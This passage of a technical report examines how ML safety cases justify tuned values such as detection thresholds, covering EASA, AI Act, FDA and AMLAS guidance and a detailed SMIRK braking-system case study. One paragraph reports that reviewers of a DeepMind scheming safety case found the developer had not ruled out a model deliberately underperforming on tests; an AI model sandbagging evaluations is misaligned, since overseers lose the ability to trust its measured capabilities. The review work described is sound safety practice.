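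In June 2026, the agency proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August. Developers who use reinforcement learning have more values to justify, such as the penalty weight in the sepsis model. Until the agency finishes these texts, Issue 02 remains the reference for supervised models.

### Road vehicles and medical devices

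For road vehicles, the main international document is ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, lists it among recent standards. UL 4600 is a US standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars. Both rely on a structured safety argument with supporting evidence. A company following them needs to explain a tuned value wherever its argument depends on that value, so the depth of the record depends partly on how the company writes the argument. Neither standard is law by itself, but a contract or a regulator can require compliance.

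The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) deals with tuning mainly through planned changes. In guidance finalised in December 2024, it explains how a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with an application to sell a medical device that uses AI. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The guidance consists of recommendations, but this permission doesn't cover any change the manufacturer makes without following the authorised plan.

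| Document | Status in October 2026 | Does it call for the value? | Does it call for the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Voluntary guidance | Yes, for key decisions | Yes |
| AI Act, Annex IV | Law, applying from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not explicitly | Yes, for key design choices |
| AI Act, Annex XI | Law, applying since August 2025 | Not explicitly | Yes, for key design choices |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, with binding rules in preparation | Yes | Yes, in the planning documents |
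| ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600 | Voluntary standards | If the safety argument depends on it | If the safety argument depends on it |
| FDA guidance on change plans | Recommendations, with conditions once the FDA authorises a plan | For planned changes | Yes, with test methods and acceptance criteria |

The two annexes of the AI Act have the most legal force but are vague about hyperparameters, while EASA's guidance mentions them explicitly but is not yet binding. A company that kept the full entry for its yard vehicle would have most of what any of these documents could require about the threshold. A company that recorded only what the documents clearly require could leave out the number of failed trials.

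### Retuning after release

Changing a threshold on a working system can take seconds, and the people who do it may not be the ones who chose the original value. School officials, for example, raised the sensitivity of Evolv's weapons scanners. A provider that lets customers adjust a threshold should tell them which range the tests cover and how the rate of each kind of error changes across that range.

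Suppose the yard manager is tired of the false braking and asks for a threshold of 0.34. With the weak entry, a technician has no reason to refuse. The full entry shows that 0.32 already missed more pedestrians than the team's 1.5% target allows, so the technician can see that 0.34 would need a new test and probably fail it.

The company could prepare for such requests with a plan like those the FDA authorises. The plan might let engineers choose any threshold between 0.24 and 0.36 when new footage becomes available, as long as they apply the original selection rule and then test the result on 3,000 new clips with pedestrians. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 2%, the model could miss no more than 47 of them, and it would also have to meet the limit on false braking. The engineers would log the new value and its results, but would not have to justify the method again.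 A threshold of 0.40 or a different rule would need a new justification.

Annex IV of the AI Act allows the same approach. It requires providers to describe in detail the changes they have determined in advance, along with the technical solutions that keep the system compliant. For systems that continue to learn after release, the Act does not count these changes as a substantial modification, so they do not require a new conformity assessment. Providers must also describe other relevant changes made during the system's life.

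The value may need a new justification even if it stays at 0.30, for example if the vehicle moves to a yard with poorer lighting, the company retrains the detector, or the scores shift when the model runs on a different chip. EASA's concept paper has a table showing which objectives apply again after four kinds of change to an approved system.

If a system moves to a new airport, EASA does not expect the requirements for the learning process to change, so the earlier account of the hyperparameters can still be used, but the objectives on training results and verification apply again. All the learning objectives apply if the system takes on a new function, such as detecting drones instead of aircraft, or if the development software changes, for example through an update to the machine learning framework. A new software version can alter a default value or the order of random operations, so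 the old settings may produce a different model even when the task and the data are the same.

When the hardware changes, by contrast, EASA expects no change to the learning objectives, but most of the objectives on implementing the model apply again. For a threshold close to a limit, the test on the new hardware matters most because of differences in rounding. If that test fails, the developers have to retune, and the reasons recorded for the old value no longer suffice.

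If a system adjusts its own weights in use, its developer would need to justify values that nobody has seen yet. Adelard considers this infeasible in most cases, because the developer would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe. EASA does not accept such systems at this stage. The yard company could still collect footage from its vehicles, but it would retrain the detector separately and test the new version before installing it.

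A safety assessment sometimes becomes stricter while the system stays the same. For example, a detector that began as a driver aid might later have to stop the vehicle without a driver. EASA allows developers in this position to reverse-engineer missing or inadequate records. They can recover some values from the saved model and measure the effect of neighbouring thresholds at any time, but they cannot find out how many thresholds someone tried in a spreadsheet three years ago, or whether the selection rule was set before the scores were known.

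### Trade secrets and workload

Companies have commercial reasons to keep hyperparameters confidential. A learning-rate schedule may have taken months of expensive experiments to find, and a competitor could use it at once. *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, a 2018 paper by Wang and Gong that Ashmore and colleagues cite, shows that an outsider with the training data and access to the model can sometimes estimate its hyperparameters. Secrecy can also help safety, because someone who knows the threshold of a weapons scanner or a safety classifier may find it easier to stay just below it.

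These are good reasons not to publish the log, but weak reasons to withhold it from an assessor. Under the AI Act, authorities that receive technical documentation must protect trade secrets. An assessor could also inspect the log at the company's offices without taking a copy. The company could tell the public how it chose a loss weight, how many values it tried and what miss rate resulted, without disclosing the weight. Readers would learn more about safety from this than from the weight alone.

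Secrecy is a bigger problem when one company buys a model from another. For models bought off the shelf, EASA does not apply LM-02, the objective that covers hyperparameter settings. The buyer can rely on the seller's documentation for several other objectives, including stability analysis. If the documentation is insufficient, the buyer has to meet those objectives itself. A buyer without the training data or the settings could hardly test whether training with a different seed changes the model. It would have to negotiate access before the purchase, or choose a seller that keeps better records.

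The workload is also a fair objection. A detector can have dozens of hyperparameters, and recording ten items for each would fill the log with entries that nobody reads. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, argues that assurance effort should be proportionate to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the system. AMLAS likewise requires records only for key decisions.

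A team can identify the key decisions by changing each value within a plausible range and checking whether any safety requirement comes close to failing. For the yard vehicle, these are probably the threshold and the weight on missed pedestrians. If halving or doubling the batch size makes no measurable difference to either kind of error, the log needs only one line with the value and the result of that check. For a very large model, the team may have to run the check on smaller versions or rely on published experience, and should record which it did.

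The effort also depends mostly on when the team writes the entry. The people setting the threshold on 5 March know the range, the rule and the failures, and can write them down in less time than it takes to run the test. If they wait until an assessor asks, they have to search old files and question colleagues, and may record a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

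## How does an assurance argument show that tuned values are appropriate?

An assurance argument shows an assessor what the reasons for choosing a value, such as a threshold of 0.30, establish about safety. A log entry can record good reasons without making this clear. The argument starts from a claim about the value and breaks it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support.

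### Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw these arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a set of diagram symbols maintained by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard (Version 3)* (2021) defines the symbols and explains how to use them. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes GSN as the most used graphical notation for assurance cases.

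In GSN, a rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. Arrows lead from a goal to its sub-goals, and from those to circles, called solutions, which each refer to an item of evidence such as a test report. A parallelogram between a goal and its sub-goals shows how the argument divides the goal. Other symbols hold the context in which a claim applies, the assumptions behind it and the justification for a step. For the yard vehicle, the top goal might be that the vehicle is acceptably safe around pedestrians. One sub-goal would be that the detector misses at most 2% of pedestrians, and the solution beneath it would be the test report.

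AMLAS supplies its arguments as patterns, which are GSN diagrams with placeholders in curly brackets for the details of a particular system. Paterson and colleagues explain that reusing an argument saves effort but can be dangerous if the argument does not suit the new system. A pattern separates the reusable structure from the details, so developers can see what they still have to supply.

### The AMLAS argument for model learning

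The pattern for model learning, the fourth of the six AMLAS stages, contains the following claims. Their wording closely follows the 2025 version, which has no G4.4.

| Claim | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| G4.1 | The development of the model is sufficient | G4.2 and G4.3 |
| G4.2 | The selected model meets the ML safety requirements on the internal test data | Internal test results, with a justification that they are good enough |
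| G4.3 | The development approach is sufficient | G4.5, G4.6 and G4.7 |
| G4.5 | The type of model is appropriate for the requirements | Model development log |
| G4.6 | The model parameters are appropriate for the requirements | Model development log |
| G4.7 | The development process is appropriate for the requirements | Model development log |

G4.2 is about the selected model, and G4.3 is about how the developers arrived at it. For the yard vehicle, the test result of 42 misses in 3,000 clips supports G4.2, and the list of 21 thresholds and the dated selection rule support G4.3. The pattern also states the constraints on development, such as cost and computing power. A larger detector might miss fewer pedestrians but run too slowly on the vehicle, so "sufficient" means sufficient among the models the vehicle can run.

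G4.6 has no placeholders, so a team can copy it unchanged into any safety case, and an assessor learns neither the value nor the limit from it. A more informative claim would be that a threshold of 0.30 on model 17 keeps missed pedestrians at or below 2% and false braking at or below 4%. The assessor could then see what result would prove the claim wrong.

### The wording in 2021 and 2025

In 2021, Hawkins and colleagues asked under G4.6 for appropriate tuning, with the reasons recorded in the log, and for parameters that suit the safety requirements. The 2025 claim keeps only the second condition, so even a value entered by mistake could satisfy it if the value suited the requirements. How the team found the value now fits better under G4.7.

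The meaning of "parameters" may also have changed. The 2021 guidance describes developers creating candidate models by tuning hyperparameters, so "appropriately tuned" most naturally refers to those. Paterson and colleagues describe learning as adjusting model parameters to reduce the loss, so their parameters are the weights, and they mention selecting hyperparameters separately. If G4.6 is about the weights, it concerns millions of numbers that nobody chose individually. The practical way to show that these are appropriate is to test the model, which G4.2 already covers. G4.6 adds more to the argument if it covers hyperparameters, including thresholds.

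### What a log can prove

The 2025 diagram shows only the development log beneath G4.6. SRI's *assurance cases*, a web page from a US research institute, recommends judging the evidence about the system at the bottom of an argument by asking how anyone knows it is true, and the reasoning steps above it by asking whether they are logical.

A development log mixes observations, such as "At 0.30 the model missed 56 of 4,000 pedestrians", with conclusions, such as "0.30 is therefore suitable for the yard". Each conclusion needs its own argument, which readers can't see if a diagram shows the whole log as one circle of evidence.

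A trustworthy log can prove that the developers ran certain trials, obtained certain scores and gave certain reasons at the time, but not that the reasons were correct. It is also weak evidence that no other trials took place. An assessor can check the scores by rerunning a few of the logged trials, but has to check the reasons against something outside the log, such as the hazard analysis or new footage.

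### Six premises under G4.6

AMLAS does not divide G4.6 any further. The six premises below are one way to divide it and do not come from AMLAS or any other standard. In these premises, "parameters" means hyperparameters.

1. The tuning target reflects the safety requirement.
2. The range of values was reasonable.
3. The search within that range was adequate.
4. The selection was not biased towards lucky results.
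5. Nearby values do not fail.
6. The deployed value is the one in the log.

To show that the target reflects the requirement, the team needs the derivation from the hazard to the number it tuned, and a review by someone who knows the yard. The yard team counted the clips in which the detector missed a pedestrian. A critic could object that this count treats a pedestrian two metres from the vehicle the same as one twenty metres away, so a threshold could meet the target while the detector misses the people in most danger. More trials would not answer the objection, because they would use the same measure. Under AMLAS, the team examines the requirements in an earlier stage, and any mistake there carries over to G4.6.

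Evidence for the range can come from trials beyond its ends or from published results on similar models. The yard team based its range on an earlier prototype, but model 17 may distribute its scores differently, so this evidence may not apply to it. The team can check a threshold range quickly by recounting model 17's errors at thresholds across the whole scale, but for a learning rate it has to rely at some point on experience with other models.

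To show that its search was adequate, the team needs to record how many settings it tried, how it chose them and how likely the search was to find a good one. The 21 thresholds cover their range well. But the training settings are more important, and if the team tried only two sets of them, those of models 12 and 17, it may have missed one that would have reduced the 2.6% miss rate at night.

Once a value meets both limits, the range and the search matter only if "appropriate" means more than meeting the requirements. If it also means that the team did not overlook a clearly safer option with similar drawbacks, the team has to show that it looked for one. British health and safety law generally expects employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which supports this stricter meaning.

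The evidence that a value was selected without bias is the trial count, the dated selection rule and the test result in the log. However, developers usually keep these records themselves, and they want the value to pass. Access records kept by another team are better evidence, and a pass on verification data is better still because it does not rely on the developers' account.

The evidence for nearby values is that thresholds of 0.28 and 0.32 also stayed within both limits on validation data. These results matter even though the vehicle will only use 0.30, because a shift in the scores after deployment would have the same effect as moving the threshold. Once training has finished, however, nearby learning rates matter mainly if the team plans to train the model again.

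The team can check the deployed value by reading it from the vehicle's configuration, but the same value can have a different effect on the vehicle than it had in development. Paterson and colleagues describe a stop-sign detector built with the software library TensorFlow and deployed with TensorFlow Lite, a lighter version that stores the weights at lower resolution. Because the lower resolution can reduce the model's performance, they call for repeating the verification on the deployment hardware. The team also needs to control changes after delivery, because checking the value at delivery does not show that it will stay the same.

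If the team is 95% confident in each premise and its doubts are independent, its confidence that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. If the doubts are related, the figure could be between 70% and 95%. A false premise removes a reason for trusting the threshold, though it does not make the threshold unsafe. The calculation shows that confidence in the whole argument can be lower than confidence in any one premise, but nobody has measured the 95%. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any proposed method of calculating confidence would give trustworthy results in practice. Proponents of these methods usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment.

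### Process evidence and test evidence

Suppose an independent team tests the yard detector on 3,000 new clips and it passes. A sceptic could say that G4.6 is now redundant, because the test's statistics do not depend on how the developers chose the threshold. They would be just as valid if the developers had picked 0.30 at random. If the detector had failed, a log full of good reasons for the threshold would not have made it acceptable.

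Testing shows whether a model is safe in the conditions sampled, but a vehicle will also meet others. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a neural network that predicts a vehicle's stopping distance. The testers try evenly spaced values of temperature, humidity and precipitation, and the model is safe at all but three points. They may need more data around those points to find out where it becomes unsafe. The model could also fail in untested conditions between the points that passed.

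Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof, can close some of these gaps. Paterson and colleagues describe using a tool called DeepCert to prove that an image classifier makes no mistakes in fog up to a certain level. But the proof covers only the images in the verification set, and only fog as the tool models it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, also hold that testing alone is insufficient for assurance.

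A tuning record may support claims about untested conditions if the reasons in it apply to those conditions. Recording that a loss weight gave the best validation score adds little, because the validation data cover much the same conditions as the test data. If the team gave dark images more weight because people in dark clothing are hard to see at dusk, that is a reason to expect better results at dusk, even if the test set has few such clips. This is still only a prediction, so the team should collect more of those clips if it can.

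The quality of the process also affects how much a passed test proves, even when two teams can show an assessor the same test result. Suppose a test passes 95% of the models that meet a requirement and 5% of those that don't. If a careful team produces 100 models and 80 meet the requirement, about 76 good models and 1 bad one pass, so roughly 1 in 77 of the passing models is unsafe. If a careless team produces 100 models and only 20 meet the requirement, about 19 good models and 4 bad ones pass, so about 1 in 6 is unsafe.

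Nobody knows these proportions for a real team, so the example shows why process evidence matters but not how much. The example also works only if the assessor can tell the teams apart. If the careless team writes a polished log, the assessor may trust its models too much.

If the model passes its tests on independent data, G4.6 adds little for a batch size. The claim matters more for a loss weight that affects conditions missing from the test set, or when the limit is too strict to test directly. In those cases the log alone is weak evidence. Developers could add the results at neighbouring values, the access records and the hardware tests to the diagram as separate solutions, each under the premise it supports.

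### Criticisms of safety cases

Britain lost a Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts that Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case was full of errors, missed the key dangers and was essentially a paperwork exercise. According to MIT's *risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the accident report found that the use of safety cases had created a "culture of paper safety" at the expense of real safety. A tuning log could fail in the same way if a team completed every item for every hyperparameter but never asked why the detector misses more people at night.

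Nancy Leveson, probably the best-known critic of safety cases, argues that they encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. A developer asked to show that 0.30 is appropriate will naturally look for results that support it. Every claim in the AMLAS pattern for model learning describes a success, and the diagram has no place for evidence against these claims. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have shown that producing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible.

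Leveson has also suggested that the bias can spread to regulators, who start to think like the people presenting the evidence when they should be challenging them. In the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Ladkin (2014) asked why, in that case, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from it. He assumed that they don't and gave no evidence for that in his reply.

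*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists other published criticisms: engineers lack guidance on how to construct effective arguments, the value of a safety case depends on the regulatory culture, and the approach handles confidence and uncertainty poorly. The patterns in AMLAS address the lack of guidance, but its guidance on tuned values stops at G4.6.

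Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern, but they reject some other criticisms for resting on false premises, such as the belief that engineers produce safety cases only at the end of development. AMLAS, for example, has developers gather the evidence as they build the model. They add that, for most safety activities, nobody has established whether they work and are worth their cost. That is a fair reply to critics who single out safety cases, but it does not show that safety cases work. Habli and Hawkins also helped to write AMLAS, whose 2025 version says that its developers are still evaluating it through case studies.

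### Defeaters and counter-cases

One way to counter confirmation bias is to search deliberately for reasons an argument might be wrong, which safety engineers call defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, which could be wrong if there is unexpected turbulence higher up.

A rebutting defeater is a counter-argument against a claim, while an undercutting defeater weakens the support for it. The detector's 13 misses in 500 night-time clips rebut the claim that a threshold of 0.30 is appropriate after dark. If the test clips came from the same few days as the training clips, that would undercut the claim, because the test would be weaker evidence that the threshold is safe, even though it might still be.

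SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) introduced symbols for such challenges, citing Haddon-Cave's criticism of bias. A dashed arrow marks a challenge, and a cross marks a claim that the challenge has defeated. A challenge can itself be challenged. For example, the company answers the night-time result by saying that vehicles drive at walking pace after dark. A reviewer could reply that a vehicle won't brake for someone it fails to detect, whatever its speed, so the restriction works only if people have time to step aside. SCSC also stresses that using GSN does not by itself create a good argument, which needs review and challenge.

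Gohar and colleagues drew on 46 papers to decide what a record of a defeater should contain. Their 16 criteria include the contributors' expertise, the conditions in which the defeater applies, its severity, the risk that remains after any fix, and the replies to it. They want teams to keep rejected arguments too, because these can be as informative as accepted ones. They have applied the criteria to two case studies but leave user studies to future work.

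They also warn that poor documentation lets people game an audit and project false confidence. A developer could answer twenty weak objections to 0.30 and leave out the night-time result. The number of defeaters a team has answered is therefore a poor measure of the argument's strength.

Outside reviewers have less reason to leave out serious objections. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case (2026)* describes three counter-cases that reviewers wrote, which are arguments against the parts of a safety case that it depends on most. One counter-case combined several weaknesses in the developer's tests of an AI model. The developer had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming, one set of tests was narrow, and other tests were less independent than a reader would assume from their number.

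A reviewer could build a case against the 0.30 threshold in the same way. One retrained copy missed 2.2% of pedestrians at this threshold, the miss rate at night was above 2%, and the search range came from a different model. The company has some answer to each fact, but together they make a stronger case for more testing.

Reviewers also need to find the argument before they can challenge it. Yu and colleagues note that the safety case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers of a case that long may check the presentation and neglect the reasoning. Yu and colleagues tested language models as reviewers and found them useful, but concluded that people still have to refine the results. If G4.6 had separate premises under it, a reviewer would at least know which parts of a long log to read.

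According to Rushby (2017) in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, an argument is compelling, and so finished, only if it is indefeasible, meaning that new information should not overturn it. This is hard to achieve for a tuned value, because new footage may always reveal a condition in which the detector does badly. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, recommend causal models of the system and its environment to make the requirements more complete. They still expect some uncertainty to remain, and want developers to revisit the argument repeatedly and be open about how strong its claims are.

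### A review with two healthcare companies

Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, asked two companies how AMLAS compared with their own practice. One company had a model that helped radiologists decide whether to recall a patient after a mammogram, and the other had a model that identified patients at high risk of needing unplanned care. Each company took part in three one-hour online workshops.

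Both companies created models, tested them and discussed trade-offs much as AMLAS describes. But they judged safety mostly by performance measures, without explicitly deriving those measures from the hazards of the wider system. They also did not use a model development log as part of a safety process, so neither had the evidence for G4.6 in the form AMLAS requires.

The company that predicted unplanned care wanted its model to have an area under the ROC curve above 0.80. This area is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who will need such care than to a randomly chosen patient who won't. It doesn't depend on the threshold, so it cannot justify a particular one. A model with an area of 0.85 could still miss most of the patients at risk if the threshold were too high. The company also wanted no missed cases for extreme events such as death, which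 is closer to a safety requirement. The company suggested that developers explain why they chose to optimise a particular measure and how that affects the other measures. This explanation would help to support the premise about the tuning target.

The mammogram company ran its model at each new site and recalibrated it with local data if necessary. If recalibration changes the threshold, each hospital needs its own log entry and evidence that the deployed value matches that entry.

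The companies also raised the issue of workload, and one said that engineers might see safety as extra work that takes them away from their main role. It proposed that a project owner map the development process and that engineers mark the stages that most affect performance, then log every change at those stages. Laher and colleagues suggest linking these changes to the safety requirements. Another view from the workshops was that software should do most of the logging.

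Laher and colleagues concluded that AMLAS is appropriate for healthcare if developers also have supplementary guidance for the field. The support for that conclusion is limited. The study involved only two companies, and its workshops discussed how they could follow the model learning stage but did not have them build the argument. The review team included employees of two health technology companies and a person who helped write AMLAS, and the programme that developed AMLAS funded the work. The finding that neither company used a development log for safety is more persuasive than the general endorsement, because the people who reported it had little to gain from it.

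## How well do published safety cases justify their tuned values?

Neither healthcare company in that review used a development log for safety, but SMIRK provides an example of a completed log. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator, and its Swedish developers published the code, the data and the safety case. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) worked through all six stages of AMLAS, which they believe is the first complete application of the method by people who did not invent it.

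SMIRK operates on a country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian present. If its radar finds an object that the car would hit within 4 seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image and gives each detection a confidence score. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that look unlike its training data. If the detection passes this check and a simple test of physical plausibility, the car brakes at full power.

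The team identified two hazards in a workshop. The first is missing a pedestrian, who is then likely to die, although the driver can still brake. The second is braking for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it.

### The detection threshold of 0.448

To limit ghost braking, Borg and colleagues require at most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres. They ran the trained detector on 27,843 validation images and chose a confidence threshold of 0.448 because it gave a rate of 0.1%.

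This threshold is the best-justified number in the development log. The entry gives the requirement, the data and the rule, so another team could repeat the choice. It closely follows the sample entry in AMLAS and, like that entry, omits the number of pedestrians missed at the threshold. The log also mentions a safety margin, but 0.1% is the limit itself, so it is unclear where the margin lies.

The 0.1% limit on false detections has a weaker basis than the threshold. Borg and colleagues adapted it from earlier research and did not derive it from an acceptable rate of ghost braking. The camera takes 10 images a second, so it takes 40 during a 4-second approach to a traffic cone. If errors in different images were independent, a 0.1% error rate per image would give a 4% chance of at least one false detection per approach. Errors in successive images tend to occur together, which lowers that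 chance, but the team would need a calculation like this to connect the limit to the risk of ghost braking.

### What the validation images could certify

A detector whose true false positive rate is exactly at the 0.1% limit would produce about 28 false positives in 27,843 images on average, so a count of 27 or 28 is hardly evidence that the true rate is lower. Showing that it is lower with 95% confidence would require at most 18 false positives, an observed rate of about 0.065%. The exact binomial test gives a p-value of about 0.032 for 18 false positives and 0.0506 for 19, which is just too high. The team would also have to count the false positives on images that it had not used to choose the threshold.

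Even 18 would be too generous, because neighbouring frames from the same simulated scenario are not independent cases. Borg and colleagues kept the frames of each sequence together when they divided the data, which keeps near-copies of training images out of the validation set but doesn't make the frames within it independent. Judging by the size of the datasets, the 27,843 images probably came from 250 to 400 scenarios. If, in the worst case, all the images in a scenario succeed or fail together, even 400 scenarios without a false positive would show only that the rate is below about 0.75%, more than seven times the limit.

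The content of the images was a bigger problem than their number. Almost all of them showed a pedestrian. Only about 0.23% of the development data, which would be about 60 images in a set of this size, showed any other object, and that object was always a cylinder.

The internal test data contained cones and spheres instead of the cylinders in the validation set. Within 80 metres, the detector produced 444 false positives in 105,588 images, a rate of 0.42%, so it failed the requirement. About 4,100 of those images contained no pedestrian, and the detector reported one in roughly a tenth of them. The overall rate is much lower because the other images did show pedestrians. A stricter count on the validation set would not have predicted this failure, since certifying the detector on cylinders does not establish how it handles cones.

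### The anomaly detector and its threshold of 0.004

The anomaly detector had been part of the design from the start, so the team did not add it just to rescue a failed test. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The team trained it on the development data, so it should rebuild familiar pedestrians well and unfamiliar objects badly. For an image with n pixel values xᵢ and rebuilt values x′ᵢ, the error is

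(1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

SMIRK rejects a detection if its autoencoder's reconstruction error exceeds 0.004. Borg and colleagues explain that at roughly this threshold, the autoencoder rejects as many validation images as there are outliers in the validation set.

That rule sets how many images the autoencoder rejects, but not which ones. If there are 60 cylinders and it rejects 60 images, each pedestrian it wrongly rejects means one cylinder wrongly accepted. The rule therefore gives equal weight to ignoring a pedestrian and braking for a cylinder. A team could defend that balance, since drivers can respond to a missed pedestrian but not to ghost braking. But the log does not include this argument, and the choice did not use any limit on missed pedestrians.

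The team gave fuller reasons for two related decisions, the minimum distance at which the check runs and the part of the image it covers. The autoencoder could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at close range, so the team plotted its errors for objects at all distances and for those beyond 10, 20 and 30 metres. A longer minimum distance made the check more accurate but meant it ran less often, and they settled on 10 metres. They also tried several ways of selecting the part of the image. Using the whole image failed because the background outweighed the object. Stretching the contents of the object's bounding box to a standard shape worked best.

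On the internal test data, the anomaly detector appeared to offer an excellent trade-off. It cut false positives within 80 metres from 444 to 13, or 0.012% of images, while misses rose from 173 to 193. It rejected every cone and sphere. The remaining 13 false positives were detections of real pedestrians whose predicted boxes overlapped the true ones too little to count as correct, and braking for them would have been right.

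### The independent verification

Engineers from Infotiv, a company that took no part in developing the model, then tested it on 208,884 new images. These showed a woman in business clothes, a child, a male construction worker, cubes and pyramids. The table gives the results against four of the requirements.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of all images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
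| Missed pedestrians within 50 m, as a share of all images | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% or 3% (see below) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The anomaly detector again rejected all the shapes and brought false positives within the limit, but misses within 80 metres rose from 210 to 2,972. It caused about 180 extra misses for every 10,000 images of pedestrians, compared with about 2 in the internal test.

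Most of the extra misses were of the construction worker, the only man in the verification data. Across all distances, misses of him rose from 54 to 2,600, while misses of women rose from 74 to 87. The development data contained a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business casual clothes, but nobody dressed for roadwork. The autoencoder probably rejected him for the same reason that it rejected the pyramids. All the extra misses were within 50 metres, where there is least time to brake. SMIRK also does not re-evaluate an object after rejecting it, so an error in one frame can make it ignore a person for the rest of the encounter.

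Borg and colleagues conclude that the model meets all its requirements. They examine its weaker results for children in detail. Most of those errors occurred beyond 80 metres, outside the range the requirements cover. They do not discuss the construction worker, even in their log of erroneous behaviour.

The paper's conclusion also depends on which version of the fourth requirement applies. In the requirements section, the detector may miss a pedestrian in more than one image in at most 1% of five-image sequences. The limit in the results tables is 3%, and the paper does not explain the difference. With the anomaly detector, 2.3% of sequences failed, which meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. One of the limits may be a misprint. If 1% is correct, the anomaly detector fixed ghost braking but made the system fail this requirement, which the pedestrian detector alone had met.

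A slightly higher anomaly threshold might accept the construction worker and still reject the shapes. The team could check this quickly, but that would mean tuning the threshold on the verification data, and the final test would then need new data. The simulator offers only eight pedestrian figures and five shapes, and the three datasets already use all of them.

### Braking in the simulator

The team also tested the complete system in 38 scenarios, 25 with a pedestrian and 13 with a shape. SMIRK never braked for a shape. In every pedestrian scenario, it braked at the first image after the predicted time to collision fell below 4 seconds, and it avoided a collision in 23 of the 25. In one of the two collisions, a pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, which hardly slowed before hitting them. In the other, SMIRK reduced the car's speed from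 11 to 3.1 metres per second. SMIRK also passed when the team repeated the scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in speeds and distances.

Four of the scenarios used the construction worker, and SMIRK braked each time. A late missed detection does no harm if the car has already started to brake, so the image tests may exaggerate the danger. But four successes don't rule out a fairly high failure rate. If SMIRK failed to brake for him in 1 encounter in 10, it would still pass all four tests about two times in three, assuming the tests were independent.

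### Ten epochs, batches of eight and default settings

According to the log, Borg and colleagues trained the detector for 10 epochs with a batch size of 8 and used no pretrained weights. The log includes no reason for any of these choices. They kept the default optimiser and loss function of YOLOv5, the open-source detector on which they built SMIRK. They chose the small version of YOLOv5 because its publisher's tests showed a good balance of speed and accuracy, and they checked that it was feasible in their own set-up.

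The appendix contains the full safety argument, including a claim that the team selected suitable parameters for detecting objects in SMIRK's operating conditions (labelled G4.5 here and G4.6 in the 2025 version of AMLAS). The appendix refers to the development log for the reasons behind all relevant decisions, but the log entry for the number of epochs and the batch size contains no reasons.

The project's online repository makes up for some of this. RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains SMIRK, provides commands for generating the data, training the detector and testing it at any confidence threshold. An assessor who doubts the 10 epochs can train for 20 and compare the results. The comparison shows whether the value works, but not why the team chose it. The repository also holds other documents and test reports, which may include reasons missing from the paper.

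The missing reasons probably matter less than the weak reason for 0.004. In tests by independent engineers, the finished detector missed only 0.18% within 50 metres without the anomaly detector. If 10 epochs had been far too few, it would probably have missed many more. But a reader could accept the explanation for 0.004 without noticing that it doesn't limit how many pedestrians are rejected.

Borg and colleagues give a clear reason for one training decision that is not in the log. By default, YOLOv5 compares versions of a model using a score that gives 10% of the weight to average precision at a box overlap of 0.5, and 90% to an average over ten overlap levels from 0.5 to 0.95. The team used only the first measure because it is easier to interpret, and they chose 0.5 after discussing example images. This suits emergency braking, where finding the person matters more than drawing a tight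 box. They call designing such a score a delicate task with unavoidable trade-offs, but they discuss it under lessons learned, so an assessor who read only the log would miss it.

### The road-sign and wildfire examples

The requirements for the stop-sign detector in the 2025 AMLAS paper are more carefully derived than SMIRK's, but the detector is an illustration with no real log. Paterson and colleagues describe the kinds of decision developers would log, such as choosing a YOLO detector because it has worked in other driving systems, blending pairs of training images, and changing the learning rate during training. They give no learning rate, number of epochs or detection threshold, so the example shows how to derive a requirement but not how to tune a value to meet it.

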